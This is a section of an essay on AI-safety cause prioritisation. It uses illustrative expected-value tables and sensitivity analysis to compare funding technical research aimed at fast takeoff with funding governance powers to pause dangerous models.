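### A comparison between technical research and governance

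Two projects can be compared by combining probability, leverage and the value of the future. Suppose one project spends $10 million on technical research aimed at fast takeoff, and the other spends $10 million on preparing a legal power to hold back dangerous models. Leverage is how much each project would reduce the risk of AI takeover if the scenario came about, in hundredths of a percentage point. A value of 1 is the best possible future. All the numbers are illustrative.

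| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Leverage of technical research | 20 | 2 |
| Leverage of governance | 2 | 4 |
| Value of the future if takeover is avoided | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Technical research has ten times as much leverage in a fast takeoff because far fewer other people would be working on the problem. Governance has less leverage in a fast takeoff because officials might act too late. Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives

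technical research: 0.2 × 20 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.84

governance: 0.2 × 2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 4 × 0.4 = 1.40

So technical research does about 30% more good than governance, even though fast takeoff probably won't happen. The next table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others fixed, for governance to do more good.

| Assumption | Starting figure | Governance is better if it is |
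|---|---|---|
| Probability of fast takeoff | 20% | below 13% |
| Leverage of technical research in a fast takeoff | 20 | below 12.7 |
| Leverage of technical research in a slow takeoff | 2 | below 0.6 |
| Leverage of governance in a fast takeoff | 2 | above 9.3 |
| Leverage of governance in a slow takeoff | 4 | above 5.4 |
| Value of the future after a fast takeoff | 0.3 | below 0.18 |
| Value of the future after a slow takeoff | 0.4 | above 0.68 |

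Governance would have to become nearly five times as effective in a fast takeoff for that change alone to put it ahead of technical research. But the ranking can reverse within the defensible range for the probability of fast takeoff, which is 5% to 50%. At 5%, governance does about one and a half times as much good as technical research, while at 50%, technical research does about three times as much good as governance.

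The leverage of technical research in a fast takeoff is just as uncertain. If returns grow with the square root of the work done rather than its logarithm, a tenfold difference in other people's work makes only about a threefold difference in leverage. The 20 then falls to about 6, and governance comes out ahead. A 40% chance that a fast takeoff leaves too little time for any technical solution would also put governance ahead.

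Technical research stays ahead if the probability of fast takeoff is 15% instead of 20%, or if its leverage in a fast takeoff is 16 instead of 20. With both changes, governance is slightly better, at 1.45 against 1.40. Even on the original figures, governance is the better choice for someone who would be a third more productive than average in governance and only average in technical research.

The comparison also leaves out any effect on takeoff speed, which could matter more than everything in the table. Suppose, as in the earlier example about neuromorphic AI, that the chance of a good outcome (no takeover) is 30% in a fast takeoff and 60% in a slow one. With the values above, a fast takeoff is worth 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and a slow one 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the governance project made fast takeoff just 0.03 percentage points less likely, for example by helping to introduce a compulsory wait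 between models, it would overtake technical research.

An error of the same size in the other direction would make technical research almost twice as good as governance. That could happen if the new power led to a long ban on training while chips piled up unused. A funder choosing between these two projects should therefore find out what officials could stop, and whether developers could keep buying chips in the meantime.
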